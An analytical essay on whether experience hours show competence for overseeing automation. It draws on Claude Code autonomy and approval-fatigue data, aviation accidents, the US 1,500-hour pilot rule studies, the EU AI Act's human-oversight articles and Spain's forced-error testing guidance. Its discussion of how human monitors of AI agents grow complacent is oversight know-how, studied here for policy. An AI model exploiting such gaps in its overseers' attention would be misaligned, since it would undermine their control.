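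Coding agents provide data on people who have used one system hundreds of times. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a user's computer. In early 2026 it asked for approval before each action by default, but users could let it approve its own actions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted in The Greek Courier, examined how this changed with experience. New users let the agent approve all its actions in about 20% of sessions, a figure The Decoder also reported, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with about 5% for new users.

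Experienced users checked fewer individual steps but interrupted more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them as interrupting when something seems unusual. If that is right, they have moved from approving every action to monitoring the work as a whole, which could be a sensible use of limited attention.

Other explanations are less flattering. A user who approves each step can refuse a bad one without interrupting the agent. Once the user turns approvals off, interrupting is the only way to stop a bad step, so interruptions might rise even if the user notices fewer problems. Anthropic notes that some people may change the default settings to suit their preferences as they get to know the product. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, so they may have differed from other users from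 the start.

The most important missing figures are the number of interrupted actions that were mistakes and the number of mistakes that nobody interrupted. Without them, an authority cannot calculate a detection rate for either group. A user with 750 sessions has learned to work differently, but could be better or worse at catching errors than a user with ten.

The approval prompts offer some evidence of complacency. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. The high rate is only weak evidence of this fatigue because, as Anthropic says, most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. A careful reviewer and a careless one could therefore have nearly the same record, as with the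 radiologist who approves 500 drafts in a row.

Anthropic has since made auto mode, which lets the agent work without asking for each permission, the default on several of its plans. The company says auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, though it has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without stopping. If the result holds, a user could have spent hundreds of hours approving actions and still be no better a safeguard than the automatic process that replaced the prompts. An authority would be unwise to treat those hours as experience in oversight.

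Carla has experience with the tool's known errors, which is the closest match to the overseer's job, but none of these studies tested that kind of experience. Teaching people about AI in general does not appear to be an adequate substitute. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had trained in AI literacy. General training can warn people that a tool makes mistakes without showing them what a particular tool's mistakes look like. Without a direct test, the argument for Carla rests on the broader evidence that skill depends on quick feedback.

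### Pilots who meet unfamiliar automation

The difference between experience of the work and experience of the system mattered in aviation before AI. On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines Flight 214, a Boeing 777, came in too low and slow at San Francisco and hit a seawall short of the runway. Three passengers died. The captain at the controls had almost 10,000 hours of total flight time but fewer than 50 on the 777, which he was still learning to fly. The instructor beside him had more than 3,000 hours on the 777 but was supervising a trainee for the first time.

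The aircraft was too high on approach, and the captain selected an autopilot mode that made it start to climb. He switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. With those settings, the automatic throttle stopped controlling speed. The captain expected it to keep the aircraft from getting too slow, but the speed fell more than 30 knots below the target before the crash. The NTSB found that the crew had not monitored the speed adequately, and listed reliance on automation, fatigue and workload among the likely reasons. It also criticised the system's complexity and how Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training explained it.

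The captain probably needed more time flying the 777, but the instructor had plenty and did not intervene in time either. A pilot could make thousands of ordinary 777 flights without meeting this trap, because the automatic throttle normally holds the speed, but an hour of well-chosen simulator practice could include it. A single accident with several causes cannot show how much each kind of experience would have helped, but this one shows that a crew with a great many hours can still misunderstand what the automation is doing.

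In *Recommended FAA Rules for a Generic, Remotely Piloted, Powered-Lift Vehicle*, written for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Martos and Duerksen (2026) simulated a remotely controlled electric aircraft that takes off and lands vertically. Three licensed pilots, with about 315, 4,000 and 7,600 hours, flew it with simplified controls and an autopilot, but had to fly the last part of the approach and land by hand. Three people who had never flown an aircraft used a more automated system called EZ-Fly, which flew the approach itself and responded to equipment failures. The results seem at first to show that pilots' hours are of no use with advanced automation.

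The non-pilots' aircraft stayed closer to the planned path. All three arrived at exactly the intended height of 10 feet above the landing point, which only one of the pilots managed. The researchers then made the battery's cooling system fail. None of the pilots got back to the landing site in time, but all the non-pilots did, because EZ-Fly took them there with almost no input from them.

These results mostly measure the automation. No pilot tried EZ-Fly and no beginner tried the simpler system, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the people from that of the controls. Six people would be too few to do so anyway. The pilots were also new to this kind of aircraft, and Martos and Duerksen acknowledge that the warning display may have contributed to the pilots' failure.

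The warning's color may even have made some of the pilots' experience a disadvantage. Two of the three had flown airliners extensively, and on those aircraft an amber light means that the crew need not act at once. In the simulator, the battery-temperature warning was yellow at first and turned red only when it was too late to save the flight. Pilots had about 30 seconds to react to the first message. Someone with thousands of hours on airliners would have had good reason to wait. Hours on one system can leave a person with habits that are wrong for another, and a rule that credits those hours in full does not account for this.

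The experiment also supports the researchers' view that some requirements for a pilot's licence have little to do with the work any more. All three pilots failed to calculate the aircraft's balance with pencil, paper and a basic calculator, although every written licence test includes that calculation. They said they now used an app. An authority has less reason to require experience in a task that software does reliably, unless the person must also notice when the software is wrong.

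One part of the experiment did resemble oversight. The researchers placed a jet on the runway during the approach to see whether anyone would report it. All three non-pilots saw it, and one stopped the automated flight plan before the researchers could remove the jet. Two of the three pilots also saw it, but the third noticed it only while passing over it. Lacking flight hours didn't hurt the non-pilots here, but seeing that a runway is occupied takes no pilot training.

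EZ-Fly made no errors in the experiment, including when the cooling failed, so the non-pilots never had to judge whether it had chosen a bad route or misread the battery. Recognising such an error would require some idea of what the aircraft should be doing. The pilots had at least begun to learn this from their hours, while the non-pilots had only a short briefing and a few practice flights to draw on.

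## Whether pilots with more hours perform better

The US requirement of 1,500 flight hours for airline first officers is the best test of premise 5, that a threshold of hours separates fit from unfit people well enough to be used for licensing. Researchers can compare pilots hired before and after the minimum rose in 2013, or pilots who qualified under different minimums.

### The crash behind the rule

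On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed on approach to Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The control column had shaken to warn the pilots that the aircraft was close to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. The captain responded in a way the NTSB called inappropriate, and the aircraft stalled and did not recover.

A 1,500-hour minimum would not have kept either pilot off the Colgan flight. *Characteristics of Pilots Involved in U.S. Air Carrier Accidents* (Boss, Depperschmidt and colleagues) lists 3,379 total hours for the captain and 2,244 for the first officer. But the first officer had fewer than 1,500 when Colgan hired her in January 2008, and *A Measure of Time* (Werfelman, 2012) reports that members of Congress cited this when they voted for the rule. She was probably only about 30 hours short. She had 774 hours on the Q400, so if she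 flew nothing else after joining Colgan, she started there with about 1,470. She could have flown the missing hours in any small aeroplane.

The captain had only 111 hours on the Q400. Boss and colleagues examined 50 major US airline accidents and found no captain with less time on type. The new minimum counted total flight time, so it did not address the captain's inexperience with the aircraft.

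While Congress was debating the law, the FAA (2010) asked an industry committee whether academic training could replace some of the hours. The law allowed this where particular courses would improve safety more than the full hours would. The FAA then set lower minimums for military pilots and aviation graduates. In 2022 Republic Airways asked the agency to let graduates of the airline's own academy qualify with 750 hours, the military minimum. The FAA refused, according to *How the 1,500-Hour Rule Transformed Airline Safety* (Perkinson, 2026), an article published by the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the union that has campaigned hardest to keep the rule.

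### The Pilot Source Studies

In four rounds of research known as the Pilot Source Studies, a team led by Guy Smith of Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University has collected records of more than 22,000 newly hired pilots at US regional airlines, the smaller carriers that serve most of the country's airports. They wanted to know which backgrounds predicted success in an airline's initial training.

| Study | Pilots | Airlines | When hired | Total hours of the pilots who did best in training |
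|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2,156 | 6 | 2005–2009 | 501–1,000 |
| 2012 | 4,024 | 7 | 2005–2011 | 1,001–1,500 |
| 2015 | 6,734 | 19 | 2013–2015 | 1,500 or fewer |
| 2018 | 9,776 | 5 | 2015–2018 | 750–1,500 |

In the first round of the *Pilot Source Study*, Smith, NewMyer and colleagues (2010) counted how many parts of the training each pilot had to repeat and noted whether the pilot finished. About three-quarters of the pilots had 1,500 hours or fewer when they started, so the later rule would have delayed many of them. Pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours averaged 0.85 repeats, and 3.5% did not finish. Pilots with more than 1,500 hours averaged 1.12 repeats, and 7.9% did not finish. Those with 500 hours or fewer fell in between, at 0.92 repeats and 4.4%. The differences were statistically significant but small. The hour bands accounted for less than half a percent of the variation in repeats.

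Two years later, *The 2012 Pilot Source Study (Phase III)* (Smith, Herchko and colleagues, 2013) repeated the study at seven other airlines and got a contradictory result. This time, pilots with 501 to 1,000 hours needed more extra training, while those with 1,001 to 1,500 needed less and were more likely to finish. The researchers called their findings on total hours inconclusive. Both studies used the same design and covered almost the same hiring years, so the best number of hours seems to have depended on which airlines took part, or on chance.

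*Pilot Source Study 2018* (Smith, Smith and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless lists both early studies as agreeing with the later finding that pilots with 1,500 hours or fewer did better. That range is wide enough to include the best group from each study, but it also includes the group that needed more extra training in 2012.

The last two rounds covered pilots hired after the rule took effect. *Pilot Source Study 2015* (Smith, Bjerke and colleagues, 2016) found that 104 pilots with up to 1,500 hours did not complete training, compared with about 231 expected if hours made no difference. Among pilots with more than 4,500 hours, 237 did not complete it, compared with 153 expected. In the 2018 study, 95.7% of pilots with 750 to 999 hours completed training, as did 94.0% of those with 1,000 to 1,500, compared with 89% overall.

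These figures may reflect differences in the pilots' backgrounds rather than harm from extra hours. By then, almost nobody could join an airline with fewer than 1,500 hours except through an approved aviation degree or the military, so the low-hour group consisted largely of people with recent, structured training. The high-hour group included people who had come to airline flying late. In 2018, 94.6% of pilots hired within five years of graduation finished, compared with 50% of those hired more than 35 years after graduation. When the researchers analysed several factors together, age was the strongest predictor of finishing, followed by years since graduation and then total hours.

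The share of pilots who did not finish also rose after the rule, from 6% in 2010 to 11% in both later studies. In a companion report, *Pilot Source Study 2015*, Smith, Smith and colleagues (2017) conclude that the new gap between earning a certificate and starting airline training weakened the benefits of pilots' earlier education. That may be right, but the airlines, applicants and training programmes had also changed.

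### What kind of hours helped

The 2015 data show a different pattern for the stage when pilots flew passengers under supervision. Pilots who needed extra supervised flying had averaged 1,079 hours in multi-engine aircraft, compared with 1,584 for those who did not. The gap in total hours was proportionally much smaller (2,696 compared with 2,914). Former airline pilots needed extra supervised flying about half as often as expected (81 cases instead of 150), while those who had mainly been flight instructors needed it more often than expected (279 instead of 211).

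The 1,500-hour total hardly reflects these differences. Many pilots build their hours by teaching beginners, and 42% of the pilots in the 2018 study had worked mainly as instructors. Pilots with an instructor's certificate were more likely to finish training, so instructing may well have helped them in ground school, but it seems to have prepared them less well for the aircraft itself.

The evidence on supervised flying is weaker than that on training, because airlines also extend supervised flying for reasons such as scheduling. The 2018 researchers tried to allow for this by counting only unusually long extensions at each airline. They found no relation between these extensions and pilots' total hours.

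### How far to trust the studies

The hours in these studies came mostly from applications and résumés. Some pilots gave careful figures and others gave estimates, sometimes months or years out of date by the time the pilots were hired. Airlines check logbooks to confirm that a pilot is eligible, but the researchers did not examine any.

The outcomes are also limited, because whether a pilot repeats a simulator lesson or finishes on schedule may not predict how safely they will fly or how well they will handle an emergency years later. No study in the series followed pilots to see who crashed. Accidents are so rare that this would have taken far more pilots and time.

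ALPA also objected that the studies' sponsors stood to benefit from them. Two organisations representing university aviation programmes commissioned the first study. One of them accredits flight degrees, and graduates with those degrees did particularly well. In *Questions for the Record*, Smith (2017) told the Senate that the researchers received no extra pay and that two universities and five major airlines paid for travel and data collection, not the accrediting body or any regional airline. The later 2018 study does list the accrediting body's research committee, two regional airlines and the regional airlines' trade association among its sponsors. Their sponsorship doesn't make the figures wrong, and the researchers did publish the awkward result from 2012.

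Smith told the Senate that the studies measured neither experience nor competence and did not contradict the rule. In his reading, they showed that pilots with more than 1,500 hours did no better in training when hours were considered alone.

### Why hired pilots can hide an effect

These studies include only pilots whom airlines had already hired, which is a deeper problem that better records would not solve. Airlines do not hire at random, and a candidate with few hours usually needs some other strength, such as a good degree or an impressive simulator test.

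Suppose 400 pilots apply to an airline. Half have few hours and half have many, and half of each group are talented. A talented pilot with few hours has an 80% chance of completing training without a repeat, and a less talented one has a 60% chance. Having many hours raises either chance by 10 percentage points. The airline takes all the high-hour applicants but only the talented low-hour ones.

The low-hour recruits will then succeed 80% of the time. So will the high-hour recruits, because half of them have a 90% chance of success and half have a 70% chance. A researcher who sees only the recruits will find no benefit from hours, even though hours help every applicant. If larger airlines have already hired half of the talented high-hour pilots, the remaining high-hour recruits will succeed about 77% of the time, and hours will appear to make pilots worse.

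Something like this may have happened at the regional airlines, because larger carriers often recruit experienced pilots from them. A pilot with 5,000 hours who applies to a regional airline may be someone the larger carriers did not want, or someone returning after years away.

The studies are fairly reassuring for an airline that wants to know whether the low-hour pilots it would choose are likely to succeed. They are less useful to a licensing authority, which has to set a minimum for everyone, including people whom a careful airline would reject but one short of pilots might hire.

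### Pilots with few hours on ordinary flights

In a 2012 study that Werfelman describes, the Australian researchers Melanie Todd and Matthew Thomas studied pilots who had finished training and were flying for airlines. They used notes from trained observers who sat on the flight deck during 287 normal short-haul flights. The observers checked whether the pilot at the controls met six criteria for a stable approach, including speed and flight path, at 1,000 feet and again at 500 feet.

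First officers with up to 1,500 hours did not differ significantly from more experienced first officers on any of these technical measures. Captains with up to 5,000 hours also did not differ significantly from those with more. The low-hour first officers left the autopilot on longer, disconnecting it at 655 feet on average, compared with 1,168 feet for the more experienced first officers. At a typical descent rate of 700 feet a minute, the more experienced group flew by hand for about 44 seconds longer on each approach.

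Todd and Thomas suggest that the newer pilots may have used the autopilot to free their attention for other tasks, which would be sensible. The experienced ones may have wanted practice before becoming captains. Whatever the reason, the pilots with the least experience got less manual practice on each flight, and recent practice was the best predictor of manual skill in the simulator studies described earlier.

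Teamwork also differed slightly. Crews in which both pilots had few hours scored lower on cooperation, and crews with a high-hour captain and a low-hour first officer scored lower on monitoring and cross-checking. Werfelman reports that the researchers thought these differences could be due to chance.

Only 17% of the first officers were in the low-hour group, which implies roughly 50 flights, and they would have flown the approach on only some of those. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. The crews may also have left the harder flights to the more experienced pilot. All the flights were routine, so the study could not show how pilots would cope when something went wrong.

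### The Australian simulator checks

Todd and Thomas (2013) filled part of that gap with *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment*, a study for the Australian Transport Safety Bureau. They used results from three airlines' simulator checks, which included engine failures and other emergencies, and from checks on ordinary flights. Many of the low-hour pilots were cadets, whom an airline selects and trains from the start. At two of the airlines, cadets had joined with fewer than 300 hours on average.

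Every pilot met the required standard by the end of the checks, although a few had to repeat something. The study therefore concluded that the low-hour pilots were no less competent or proficient than their colleagues. But it also recorded how many pilots exceeded the standard, and the high-hour pilots often did much better on that measure.

| Simulator task | Exceeded the standard, under 1,500 hours | Exceeded the standard, over 1,500 hours |
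|---|---|---|
| Airline A: engine failure in cruise | 73.9% | 87.6% |
| Airline A: normal landing | 71.0% | 88.4% |
| Airline B: aircraft handling | 15.8% | 69.3% |
| Airline B: procedures | 10.5% | 54.6% |
| Airline C: leadership and management | 39.1% | 75.2% |

At Airline B, 4 of the 19 low-hour pilots had to repeat a landing with one engine out, compared with 5 of the 150 high-hour pilots. These numbers are small, but landing with one engine out is an important manoeuvre.

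The gap in marks may exaggerate the gap in skill. Todd and Thomas warn that examiners tend to mark pilots partly by rank and experience, so the same performance could earn a newcomer 3 out of 5 and a veteran 4. At Airline B, the low-hour pilots' marks seemed to stop at 3.

Another comparison at Airline B suggests that the benefit of hours levels off. Cadets with five years at the airline and about 4,000 hours differed little in the simulator from colleagues who had joined with experience and now had about 11,000 hours. This pattern fits the plateau found among physicians and other workers, and it supports requiring some minimum experience or close supervision at the start. But the results don't show that 1,500 hours is the right minimum, because the researchers chose that dividing line in advance to match the US law.

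How much the higher marks matter for licensing depends on how hard the check is. If it is too easy, a smaller margin above the standard could be an early sign that a pilot would struggle in a harder emergency.

### The hours of pilots who crashed

Accidents seem to offer a more direct test. Boss and colleagues looked up the hours of every crew in 50 major accidents between 1991 and 2010. Of the first officers, 48 had more than 1,500 hours and two had fewer. Investigators cited pilot performance in 34 of the accidents, but in neither of the two where the first officer had fewer than 1,500 hours. Boss and colleagues concluded that the findings did not support the idea that a 1,500-hour minimum would improve safety.

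That conclusion needs a number the study did not have, which is the share of all first officers who had fewer than 1,500 hours. If the two groups flew equally often, the risk for a low-hour first officer relative to the others would be:

relative risk = (2 ÷ 48) ÷ (share of first officers below 1,500 hours ÷ share above)

| First officers with under 1,500 hours | Their accident risk compared with the others' |
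|---|---|
| 1% | about 4 times as high |
| 4% | the same |
| 10% | about 0.4 times as high |

The same 50 accidents could therefore mean that low-hour pilots were four times as dangerous as other pilots or less than half as dangerous. Boss and colleagues acknowledge that very few first officers probably had under 1,500 hours in those years, but they still draw their conclusion. The hiring records from the Pilot Source Studies don't show what share of working pilots had under 1,500 hours, because new recruits are only part of the workforce and soon exceed that number.

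Neither of the two low-hour first officers was in an accident where pilot performance was cited, but this finding is also weaker than it looks. If two of the 50 accidents were picked at random, the chance that pilot performance was cited in neither would be 16/50 × 15/49, or about 10%. The study nonetheless reports the difference as statistically significant.

Supporters of the rule could misuse the same data. First officers without an airline transport pilot certificate, which the rule now requires, were involved in 3 of 31 accidents in the 1990s and 9 of 19 in the following decade. The increase might mean that these pilots had become more dangerous, or just that airlines had hired many more of them.

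In *Letter to Senators Rockefeller, Hutchison and DeMint Regarding Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2011), the Department of Transportation's inspector general found no direct relationship between accidents and experience, because the pilots involved had widely varying hours. The inspector general did find fewer accidents among pilots with more time in the make and model they were flying. This finding also depends on how many pilots had each amount of time on type, but it is plausible given that the Colgan captain had 111 hours on type and the Asiana captain had fewer than 50 on the 777.

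### Studies that compare crash risk

Researchers can get around the missing number by following a whole group of pilots and seeing which ones crash. Todd and Thomas summarise a study of this kind by Li and colleagues (2003), in which professional pilots with fewer than 5,000 hours were almost twice as likely to crash as those with more, and the risk stopped falling at about 10,000 hours. McFadden (1996) also found that airline pilots had fewer pilot-error accidents as their total hours rose.

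These results are the best support for using hours, and they are stronger evidence than the lists of crashed crews. But the pilots Li studied flew for commuter and air-taxi operators, whose fatal crash rate per flight hour was 10 to 45 times that of major airlines. Pilots who stay in the profession for 10,000 hours may also have been more careful from the start, or have moved to safer routes and better aircraft.

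The results also don't support setting the minimum at 1,500 hours. A regulator who used Li's dividing line would have to require 5,000, which would leave airlines with very few recruits. Pilots also have to build up their hours before they join an airline, so a high minimum moves some of the learning, and some of the danger from inexperience, into small aeroplanes.

Studies of private and other non-airline flying, which Todd and Thomas also review, give mixed results. Groff and Price (2006) studied 72 accidents in poor visibility and found no effect of total hours. Bazargan and Guzhva (2011) found that less experienced pilots were more likely to make errors leading to an accident, but that more experienced pilots were more likely to be in a fatal one. Experienced pilots may take harder flights, which would make them look worse than they are.

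### Before and after the rule

ALPA's main evidence is the improvement in airline safety since the law passed. Perkinson writes that US airline accidents killed nearly 1,100 people in the 20 years before the change, and that the fatality rate fell by 99.8% between 2010 and 2024. He concludes that the rule "has saved lives". The improvement is large, but several things make it hard to credit to the rule.

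The first three years of the "after" period came before the rule applied. Congress passed the law in 2010, but airlines did not have to meet the new minimum until August 2013. The period also ends in 2024, so it leaves out two accidents in 2025 that Perkinson mentions separately.

Only two of the 50 first officers studied by Boss and colleagues had fewer than 1,500 hours, and only 12 lacked the airline transport pilot certificate, so the rule could have directly prevented roughly 12 of the 50 accidents at most. It might also prevent accidents indirectly, because pilots who start with more experience may become better captains years later. Even so, it is very hard to see how the rule could account for most of a 99.8% fall.

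The same law changed many other things. By Perkinson's own account, it improved the sharing of pilots' records, tightened limits on flying and duty time, and introduced training in recovering from a loss of control, which was the problem in the Colgan crash. It also promoted safety management systems, under which airlines look for hazards before they cause accidents. Since 2014, new airline pilots have also had to complete a course with 30 hours of classroom work and 10 hours in a simulator. The national accident rate reflects all these changes together.

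Accidents are also too rare to reveal a modest benefit. There were 50 major accidents in about 139 million departures between 1991 and 2010, or roughly 25 every ten years. If a rule prevented one accident in ten, there would be 22 or 23 in a decade instead of 25, but the count would often vary by five in either direction by chance alone. Deaths vary even more, because one crash can kill hundreds of people or nobody. For the same reason, the rule's critics cannot treat a decade with no visible improvement as proof that the rule has no effect.

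A comparison with European airlines could help separate the effect of the 1,500-hour minimum from other causes of the American improvement. European airlines may still hire first officers with a few hundred hours who have trained specifically for airline work, some of them on a multi-crew pilot licence. If the minimum caused most of the American improvement, European airlines should have improved much less over the same years. Perkinson does not make this comparison. It would need to use accident rates per departure and allow for differences in training, which the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, attributed in 2011 partly to "varying philosophies and circumstances". A good European record would show that low-hour first officers can be safe after that kind of training, but not that they would be equally safe without it.

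### The dispute in 2026

The 1,500-hour rule has survived. Bryan Bedford, who now heads the FAA, used to run Republic Airways, the company that asked for the 750-hour exemption, but in December 2025 he told a Senate committee that he fully supported the rule in conjunction with structured training. Perkinson quotes him as saying he had supported it all along, "contrary to what some of the press might say".

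Some airlines have tried to avoid the flight-hours requirement. In 2025 the Department of Transportation approved a SkyWest subsidiary to fly scheduled passengers in 30-seat jets under the rules for commuter operators. ALPA, a pilots' union, regards this as a way of avoiding the requirement.

In 2024 Congress passed a law that could lead to another form of training credit. It gave the FAA until November of that year to set up an Enhanced Qualification Program, in which airlines and others would teach a standard national curriculum to pilots seeking the restricted certificate. GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026) found that by February 2026 the FAA had settled the requirements internally but had not issued them or set a date for doing so. GAO recommended that the FAA announce a timetable, and the Department of Transportation agreed.

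Much of the argument is now about the supply of pilots. GAO found that supply had been recovering, partly because larger airlines had slowed their hiring. Average pay for first-year first officers at regional airlines had also risen, from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024. But in May 2026 the head of the regional airlines' trade association said that major airlines' hiring had again outpaced the supply of new pilots in the first quarter, and that training could cost up to $200,000, according to CAPA's *Regional Airline Association CEO* (2026).

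A pilot shortage would make the rule more expensive, but neither a shortage nor a surplus would show whether the required hours make pilots safer. The Enhanced Qualification Program could provide better evidence if airlines kept comparable records of how its graduates and other recruits performed in the same simulator emergencies, both on joining and several years later.

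## What current rules ask of people who oversee automated systems

The European Union's AI Act has no equivalent of the 1,500-hour rule. Articles 14 and 26 require organisations to assign oversight of certain AI systems to competent people, but they set no minimum experience and require no examination. Among the rules for automated vehicles and drones, some count years of driving, some require training, and some leave most of the decision to the company that employs the operator.

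### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU AI Act's oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, lending, education and the courts. The Act divides these duties between the provider, which puts the system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. A hospital that buys an AI tool for reading X-rays is a deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online version of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists five things an overseer must be able to do. Overseers must understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice odd behavior. They must stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and be able to disregard or override it. They must also be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

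The duty falls mainly on the system's design, because the provider must supply the system in a form that enables an overseer to do the things on this list. A clear display, an accurate manual and a working stop button could satisfy much of Article 14 before the hospital has chosen an overseer. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, such features provide causal power and some epistemic access, but they can't make the overseer pay attention.

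The item on automation bias requires the least. An overseer can be aware of the tendency and still give in to it, as the physicians trained in AI literacy apparently did when a model gave them wrong advice. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

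The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the necessary support. It does not define how much competence is necessary or how anyone should demonstrate it, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own staff. The hospital in the earlier example could appoint Anna, who has read X-rays for twenty years; Ben, who has used the tool daily for two years; or Carla, who has spent six months studying its mistakes. It could also set its own minimum hours or examination.

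Authority and support come from the employer, so neither a logbook nor a test of the individual could show them. An overseer who has to ask a manager before stopping the system lacks the authority the Act requires, even with 10,000 hours of experience.

Article 14 sets one staffing number, for remote biometric identification, in which a system recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. At least two competent people must separately verify and confirm a match before a deployer acts on it. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm only 16% of the false matches, compared with 40% for a single reviewer. But if the same resemblances fool both of them, the figure stays at 40%. EU or national law can waive the requirement for police, migration, border and asylum uses where it considers two reviewers disproportionate,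 and these are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

### When the duties begin

Deployers don't have to follow these provisions yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* confirms both dates. According to Bauer, the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, just before the original deadline of 2 August for the listed uses. The EU attributed the delay partly to the late arrival of the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

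An X-ray tool would probably count as a medical device, in which case the hospital would have until August 2028 to comply. The Commission can also limit how far Article 14 applies to such products if existing product law gives at least the same protection. It cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital would still have to assign competent people.

If a system was already on the market or in use before the relevant date, the duties will apply only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private company that keeps an old recruitment tool unchanged might therefore never have to meet Article 26 for the people who oversee it.

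Article 4, on AI literacy, has applied since February 2025 and covers all AI systems. It originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff had enough AI literacy. Since the amendment, they need only take measures to support its development and do not have to guarantee any individual's level. The EU said the stricter duty did not suit every organisation and put an extra burden on smaller companies especially. Employers must consider their staff's experience when choosing these measures, but the article requires no minimum experience. A company can therefore comply with Article 4 without checking whether its overseers would notice a wrong output.

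### What an inspector could check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) identifies effective human oversight as a requirement that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address. The problem also exists outside Europe. The paper names Argentina, Bahrain, South Africa and Uganda among the countries whose rules already give people a part in automated decisions, though in vaguer terms than the AI Act.

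Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, says that the Act requires overseers to be able to override the system, but a regulator can observe only procedure, such as whether a company assigned and trained someone. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes companies that assume an organisation chart is enough to prove competent oversight.

An organisation chart shows only that someone has the duty of oversight. Even a plain log of reviewed cases would be better evidence, because it would show that the person had done some reviewing. This is a reason to count hours, which are weak evidence of competence but may be stronger than what many employers would otherwise offer an inspector.

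Article 26 will also require deployers to keep the logs that a high-risk system generates automatically, for at least six months. If the logs include the overseer's decisions, an inspector could calculate how often the overseer rejected an output, but would not know which rejections were right. A deployer that deleted its logs after six months would lose most of the record of an overseer who had worked there for years.

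Bauer's alternative is to make somebody pay when oversight fails. In his model, a provider shows that its people can step in by promising compensation if they don't. Suppose a failure costs the client €100,000, and the client can prove only half of such failures. The promised payment must then be at least €200,000 to cover the client's average loss:

required payment = loss ÷ chance of proving the failure

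Proof becomes harder if the AI that does the work and the AI that checks it share the same underlying model, because they may make the same mistakes. Courts may also refuse to enforce a payment larger than the actual loss, and Bauer knows of no court that has allowed one in order to preserve human skill. He also calibrated the main figures in his model instead of measuring them. If courts did enforce such promises, a company would have a financial reason to find out whether its overseers were competent, by whatever method worked, and the Act would not have to specify hours or tests.

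### Spain's guidance and the draft European standard

Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), has published more specific, non-binding guidance on Article 14. The guidance grew out of a pilot scheme in which companies worked with the authorities on how to comply with the Act. AESIA recommends training everyone who interacts with a high-risk system and then evaluating what they learned. It does not recommend a number of hours of training or experience.

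AESIA also proposes a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the deployer can see whether people notice. In one example, a system suggests an unsuitable insulin dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to spot the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. In another, an official must notice that a proposed welfare payment does not fit a family's income and needs. These seeded errors test the overseer's actual job much more directly than a count of hours would.

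The forced-error mode would run only in a test environment, because a false dose in ordinary use could harm a patient. AESIA suggests using the mode before a system goes live and as a training exercise, but sets no pass mark. Its list of recommended documents includes the provider's manuals for the mode but no record of how each overseer performed. A hospital could follow that list and still be unable to show an inspector whether its doctors caught the errors.

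For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action, even when there are many. The system would record both the action it proposed and the one the person chose. This would produce long, detailed records of experience, but it could also cause the approval fatigue that Anthropic described among users of its coding agent.

A European standard should eventually provide more detail. Its drafters first planned to cover oversight in part 1, prEN 18229-1, but moved it to part 3, and part 1 is now about logging. DIN, Germany's standards body, published the part 3 draft, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August and invited comments until 7 October. The draft's headings include testing for automation bias, training material, the time available to react, and overload. None mentions hours or experience. The only heading on reviewers' competency is under remote biometric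 identification, for which the Act already requires two people.

Experience hours could still become compulsory for a particular product. *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), from the German technical association VDE, describes an earlier plan for the standard, under which the provider's instructions for use would state what competency the deployer's overseers need. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so if a provider specified 500 hours of experience, or a score on a forced-error test, its customers would probably have to comply.

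Providers have reasons both for and against making such a requirement demanding. A demanding requirement makes the product harder to sell, since customers must find or train qualified staff. But it also lets the provider blame the customer after an accident if the customer appointed an overseer who did not meet it. Neither reason has much to do with how many hours of experience an overseer needs.

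### Test drivers and remote staff in California

California adopted new rules for automated vehicles in 2026. Some took effect immediately and others will follow in stages, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The rules distinguish people who can drive the vehicle from people who can only assist it.

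A test driver sits in the vehicle. The *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) explains the rules, describes the work as monitoring the road, the vehicle's steering and braking, and the automated driving system, while being ready to take over immediately. A remote driver steers and brakes from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information or advice, without driving it, when it cannot determine how to proceed, for example when a lorry is blocking its lane.

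Hours of ordinary driving are probably more relevant to the first two jobs than to the third. A remote assistant has to understand a scene quickly through cameras and respond to the vehicle's request, and may spend much of a shift waiting for requests. A log of requests answered, with some record of which answers were right, would be better evidence of competence than a log of hours on duty.

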